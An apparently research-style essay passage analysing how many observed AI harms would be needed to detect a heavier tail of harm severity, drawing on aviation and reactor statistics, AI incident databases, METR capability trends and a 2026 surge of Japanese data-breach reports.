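Commercial jets are a good test case because the industry counts both accidents and flights carefully. Airbus divides jets into four generations. The fourth and latest began with the A320 in 1988 and added fly-by-wire controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) gives a ten-year average of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for the fourth generation, compared with 0.12–0.14 for the third.

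According to Airbus' *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°*, fourth-generation jets made about 21 million flights in 2025. At 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, that implies less than one a year. At that pace, detecting a halving of the power-law exponent for deaths per accident would take about 18 years, and detecting a doubling would take about 28. An airliner holds only a few hundred people, so any power law could cover only a short range of deaths.

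The difference in frequency between the two generations is much easier to detect. Ten years at these rates would bring roughly 8 fatal accidents for the fourth generation and 18 for the third, even though the fourth makes more flights. Those counts are enough to show that the newer jets have fewer fatal accidents per flight, but a test using them would detect a doubled exponent only a little more than a third of the time.

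Airliners also change slowly for a modern technology. An older edition of Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* reports that fourth-generation airliners' share of flights grew from 34% to 52% over a decade. Researchers therefore have decades to study each generation, whereas AI models can be replaced within months.

Annual figures are too noisy to reveal a change sooner. Airbus' *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025) counts no fatal accidents in 2023 and four in 2024. Airbus uses ten-year moving averages to smooth out such swings, but if the accident rate suddenly doubled, the average would show only half of the increase after five years.

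Investigations add another delay. The deadliest jet crash of 2025 killed 260 people, but Airbus left it out of its statistics because investigators had not yet established the cause. This rule is reasonable for studying causes, but it can exclude the most important event from a study of severity when that event is needed to detect a change.

New reactor designs produce even fewer events. Wheatley and colleagues found a recent rate of about 0.003 costly accidents per reactor-year for all reactors. At that rate, 20 reactors of a new design would have one such accident about every 17 years. It would take about 250 years to observe 15, far longer than the reactors would run.

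### Why pooling doesn't solve the problem

All reactor designs combined have more than one costly accident a year, so 15 events would take only about 13 years to accumulate. But the combined record can describe the new design only if that design has the same exponent as the others, and the researchers are trying to find out whether it does.

Suppose the older designs have an exponent of 0.55 and the new one has half that. If 20 of the world's 388 reactors have the new design and every reactor is equally likely to have an accident, the pooled exponent is 0.52. The pooled estimate would have a small standard error but would greatly understate the risk of an extreme accident at the new reactors.

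A compromise is to use data from the older designs as a prior, but how much weight to give those data depends on how much exponents have differed between past designs. Four generations of jets provide only three transitions to learn from, and few of the generations have had enough fatal accidents to estimate an exponent precisely.

### When use grows fast enough

Heavy use can produce enough events to detect a change even when a technology is very safe. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives a rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights, based on figures from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. At more than 35 million flights a year, this rate produces around 50 accidents annually. Detecting a halved accident rate takes about 49 accidents before the change and 25 after it, so one year on each side would be enough.

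Changes in the rate of fatal accidents take longer to detect. New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016, or a little under 50 in five years. At that rate, comparing two five-year periods is about enough to detect a halving. Changes in severity are the hardest to judge. In 2025 the accident rate fell but deaths rose to 394, mostly because of two of the year's eight fatal accidents.

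Growth can speed up detection much more when a technology is new. Suppose the technology causes one exceedance a year at first and its use doubles every year, while the risk per use stays constant. It then takes 3.5 years to reach 15 exceedances instead of 15 years. If a new version replaces the old one every two years, the first version produces about 4 exceedances, the second 17 and the third 69. If the old exponent is already known, the delay formula implies that the second version would produce enough exceedances to detect a halved exponent, and the third enough to detect a fall by a factor of 1.5.

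This works only if use grows faster than safety improves. If engineers halved the risk per use every year, there would still be one event a year, and each version would have only about two events. Growth also brings new users and settings, which can change the exponent even if the technology stays the same. The extra evidence also comes from extra harm. With an exponent of 0.53, the largest of the third version's 69 events would typically be almost 3,000 times the threshold.

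## Could AI harms supply enough observations in time?

AI harms probably can't supply enough observations in time to show whether the worst harms are getting worse. AI capabilities may change greatly within a year, and detecting even a halved tail exponent in that time would take about 15 large harms of known size. Existing databases contain few large harms and mostly don't record their size. A change in how often harms occur is much easier to detect. When reports of data breaches surged in Japan in October 2026, the rise was obvious within days.

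### How long might a regime last?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about a year.

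Suppose a tenfold longer horizon changes what models can do so much that earlier harms no longer help predict later ones. Each regime would then last about a year. The table gives the number of exceedances needed each year, using the delay formula if the old exponent is known and the sample-size formula, with 80% power, if it is not.

| Regime lifetime | Exceedances per year to detect a halved exponent | A doubled exponent | A fall by a factor of 1.5 | A halved or doubled exponent, with only the previous regime as baseline |
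|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15 | 24 | 49 | 33 |
| 5 years | 3 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 years | 1.5 | 2.4 | 5 | 3.3 |

A well-tuned rule that tests only for a halving might need about eight events instead of 15. Eight large, comparable harms in a year would still be a lot, while three every two years would be much less surprising. The answer therefore depends heavily on the assumed regime lifetime. Nobody has shown that the distribution of harm severities changes whenever the time horizon grows tenfold.

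The doubling time itself is fairly secure. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at 131 days for models released since 2023. At that rate, tenfold growth would take about 14 months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

It is less clear what a tenfold increase means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. Harm also depends on who uses the models, what they use them for and which safeguards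 are in place, and these may change faster or slower than the models.

### What the severity ratings can show

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is one of the largest collections of AI harms. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the 1,498 incidents it held as of June 2026. Each incident has a rating from 0 to 5 for each of ten types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a rating of 5. The record covers over a decade, going back to at least 2015, but the test would need more than ten top-rated financial harms in a year.

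The ratings rank incidents but do not measure how much their losses differ. If the other 322 incidents all have financial ratings from 2 to 4, then 3% of the 332 incidents rated 2 or higher reach the top rating. The tail exponent is then about 0.5 if each step up the scale means ten times the loss, 1.1 if it means three times the loss, and 1.7 if it means twice the loss. With suitably chosen boundaries between ratings, any exponent would fit the counts perfectly.

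Ratings could still reveal a change in the exponent, even though they can't reveal its value. Under a power law, if the exponent halves, the share of events above any fixed size becomes the square root of the old share. The share of events with the top rating would rise from 3% to 17%, for example, whatever loss that rating stands for. But this works only if the top rating stands for the same loss in both periods, and raters who rely on news stories may not be that consistent. The ratings also can't show whether the tail follows a power law.

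Giudici and colleagues measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the five positive ratings, which avoids treating the ratings as amounts. They suggest that the types of harm with the most uneven spread may deserve a closer look. Environmental harm ranks first, with an index of 0.461. The maximum, 0.462, would mean that every incident had the same rating. Environmental harm ranks first because nearly all incidents have the same low rating for it, which is a poor reason to give it priority. Giudici and colleagues do warn that a high index doesn't mean greater severity.

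### When the news decides what counts

Journalists are more likely to report large harms than small ones, which makes the tail look heavier than it is, just as overlooking small wars does in war data. If the true tail exponent is 1 and a harm ten times as large is twice as likely to make the news, the exponent among reported harms is 0.70.

News reports of AI incidents can rarely be checked against better data, but those about autonomous vehicles can, because California requires companies that test the vehicles to report every collision within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the monthly number of these reports with the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on the media. The correlation was only 0.12, and there was no significant correlation even after allowing for delays of up to six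 months. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but incidents in the media-based database rose.

The same study looked at the severity of 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Of these, 33 were negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe. Abraham and colleagues gave the four categories weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, and added up the weights of each month's incidents. The monthly total rose over time (p = 0.078), which they take as a sign that incidents may be shifting towards greater impact.

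The evidence for such a shift is weaker than the p-value suggests. A monthly total also rises when incidents become more common, and in one of the paper's models the number of incidents grew by 44% about every three years (p = 0.007). The ratings also measure harm poorly, because they come from a field about national security. Fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018 are not rated severe, while allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software are rated substantial. By a rough calculation, rating those two crashes as severe would reverse the upward trend.

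Better ratings would not make up for the shortage of data. With only three substantial incidents, the standard error of an estimated exponent would be 58% of its value, even if each harm were measured exactly.

### A surge of data breaches in Japan

Japanese companies must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorized access a month from April to June, and then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Reports averaged about 7 a day from April to September and 52 a day in October. If the reports were independent, a single day at the new rate would be enough to show that the rate had changed.

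Nippon.com reports that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools. ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office describes the use of AI only as a possibility. The number of reports can't show whether AI was involved or how large the worst breaches were.

The Personal Information Protection Commission does publish some information on the size of breaches. The table combines the monthly figures from its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent trends in these breaches.

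| People affected | Reports, April–September | Reports, 1–16 October |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or fewer | 1,093 | 588 |
| Over 100,000, up to 1 million | 39 | 23 |
| Over 1 million, up to 10 million | 17 | 18 |
| Over 10 million | 2 | 4 |
| Unknown | 113 | 197 |

Breaches affecting more than 100,000 people became about nine times as frequent. To test whether they also became more severe, we can fit a power law to the three highest bands, with 100,000 people as the threshold. The tail exponent is 0.56 for April to September and 0.41 for October (p ≈ 0.14 for the difference). The October exponent could plausibly be anywhere from half the earlier one to about 10% above it, so the tail may have become much heavier or not changed at all.

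If the true exponents are 0.56 and 0.41, reliable detection requires at least 78 exceedances in the baseline period. The April–September baseline has only 58, and waiting for more breaches would not increase that number. Extending the baseline further back would help only if conditions were stable over the longer period.

The power law also fits badly, so the two exponents are only rough summaries of the tail. About 40% of the breaches affecting more than 100,000 people affected more than a million, but only 15% of those above a million exceeded 10 million. Under a power law the two shares would be equal, and chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. A possible explanation is that few Japanese organisations hold data on more than 10 million people.

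In October, reports of unknown size outnumbered those known to exceed the threshold by more than four to one, and the missing sizes could change the result. A company and its contractor may both report the same breach, and one attack on a cloud provider can affect many customers, so there are fewer independent events than reports. The figures are also preliminary and exclude sectors such as finance and telecommunications, whose companies report to other authorities.

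### Will there be time to learn?

Some people expect AI to change too fast for this kind of evidence to accumulate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses METR's assessment of the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. He thinks it would probably kill everyone if it came that quickly.

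On that view, the first catastrophe of the worst kind would also be the last, so no one could use it in a statistical test. The danger exists even if such an outcome is uncertain. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion of damage, and society could not recover from an event that did $10 trillion of damage. If the exponent has fallen from 1 to 0.5, each event above the threshold has a 1% chance of being that large. There is then a 14% chance that at least one of the 15 events needed to detect the change is irrecoverable, compared with 0.15% if the exponent is still 1.

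Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that AI is likely to automate AI research sooner than he had thought. But he considers a runaway acceleration after that point "far from inevitable", partly because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress.

Others doubt that we can learn much from benchmarks about the pace of change in the real world. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, extrapolations from METR's measurements give time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's own tests, staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

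If Naam is right, regimes may last for years, so fewer harms are needed each year. But slow progress doesn't guarantee that moderate harms will come before catastrophic ones. Abraham and colleagues do suggest that every serious incident may have less serious precursors, and that responding to fast-growing types of incident could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Their two case studies show when this is likely to work. After one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended all its autonomous operations within nine days. Nobody needed a statistical test, because a single accident revealed a problem and one company controlled the cars. Nobody had that control over deepfake software, which users had copied thousands of times before any authority could act. The estimated risk stayed high for the 43 months from March 2022 to the end of the data.

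The same distinction applies to language models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it after a moderate harm, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Having time to learn from moderate harms therefore helps much less with downloadable models, even if progress is slow.

### What could make up for the missing observations?

Mandatory reporting would help most with measuring how often incidents occur. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Such rules reduce the dependence on journalists, and the Japanese figures show how quickly mandatory reporting can expose a surge. Abraham and colleagues propose extending Article 73 to all types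 of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. They also suggest legal protection for companies that disclose near misses.

Reports also need a measure of use. The California data include the number of miles driven, so researchers can tell whether incidents increased because the cars became more dangerous or because they were driven more. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents in the media-based database was roughly flat and the rate per mile appeared to fall, although the fall was not statistically significant. AI companies could report the number of users or requests, but a request to summarise an email carries a very different risk from a request to operate a power station.

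A new reporting rule also starts a new record, with no comparable earlier data. Detecting a halved or doubled exponent with 80% power requires at least 16 exceedances before the change. At five exceedances a year, collecting this baseline would take more than three years, and a one-year regime would have ended by then.

Common severity scales would make the reports easier to compare. Abraham and colleagues recommend established scales such as KABCO, which grades road crashes from property damage to death. Using KABCO would stop a fatal crash from counting as minor, but death is its highest grade, so a crash that kills one person gets the same grade as one that kills fifty.

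Regulators should therefore record deaths, financial losses and people affected as numbers. If exact figures are too sensitive or uncertain, wide bands with fixed boundaries work almost as well. In the Japanese data, the tenfold bands reduced precision about as much as losing a sixth of the events would.

Capability evaluations might serve as a measured driver of the change, as global temperature does in climate science. But researchers would still need data on harms to estimate how the exponent depends on capability, because no theory predicts it. If the logarithm of the exponent falls linearly with measured capability, and the exponent halves over the record, a test needs roughly 200 exceedances for 80% power.

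Evaluations are more useful as direct evidence of a model's capabilities before it harms anyone. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they are probably a better guide to the risk of cyberattacks than to that of fraud or political manipulation.

Alarm thresholds set in advance prevent people from choosing a standard after seeing the data. If the Japanese commission had decided in spring to treat 400 reports in a month as an emergency, September's 303 would not have triggered the alarm, but October's reports would have triggered it after about eight days. This alarm works because there are so many reports. If a one-year regime produced only five large harms, an alarm for any harm in the top 1% of the old distribution would detect a halved tail exponent only 41% of the time, and it would go off 5% of the time even if nothing had changed.

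The quality of the data matters as much as the threshold. Abraham and colleagues classified each month into one of six phases of risk, first using incidents reported in the media and then using California's collision reports. The two classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance. An alarm based on news counts would therefore be little better than a random one.

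An alarm tied to evaluation results would have far more data, because developers can run thousands of tests on each new model. They would still have to decide which results justify delaying or restricting a release, and to do so before enough harms have occurred to show whether they chose correctly.
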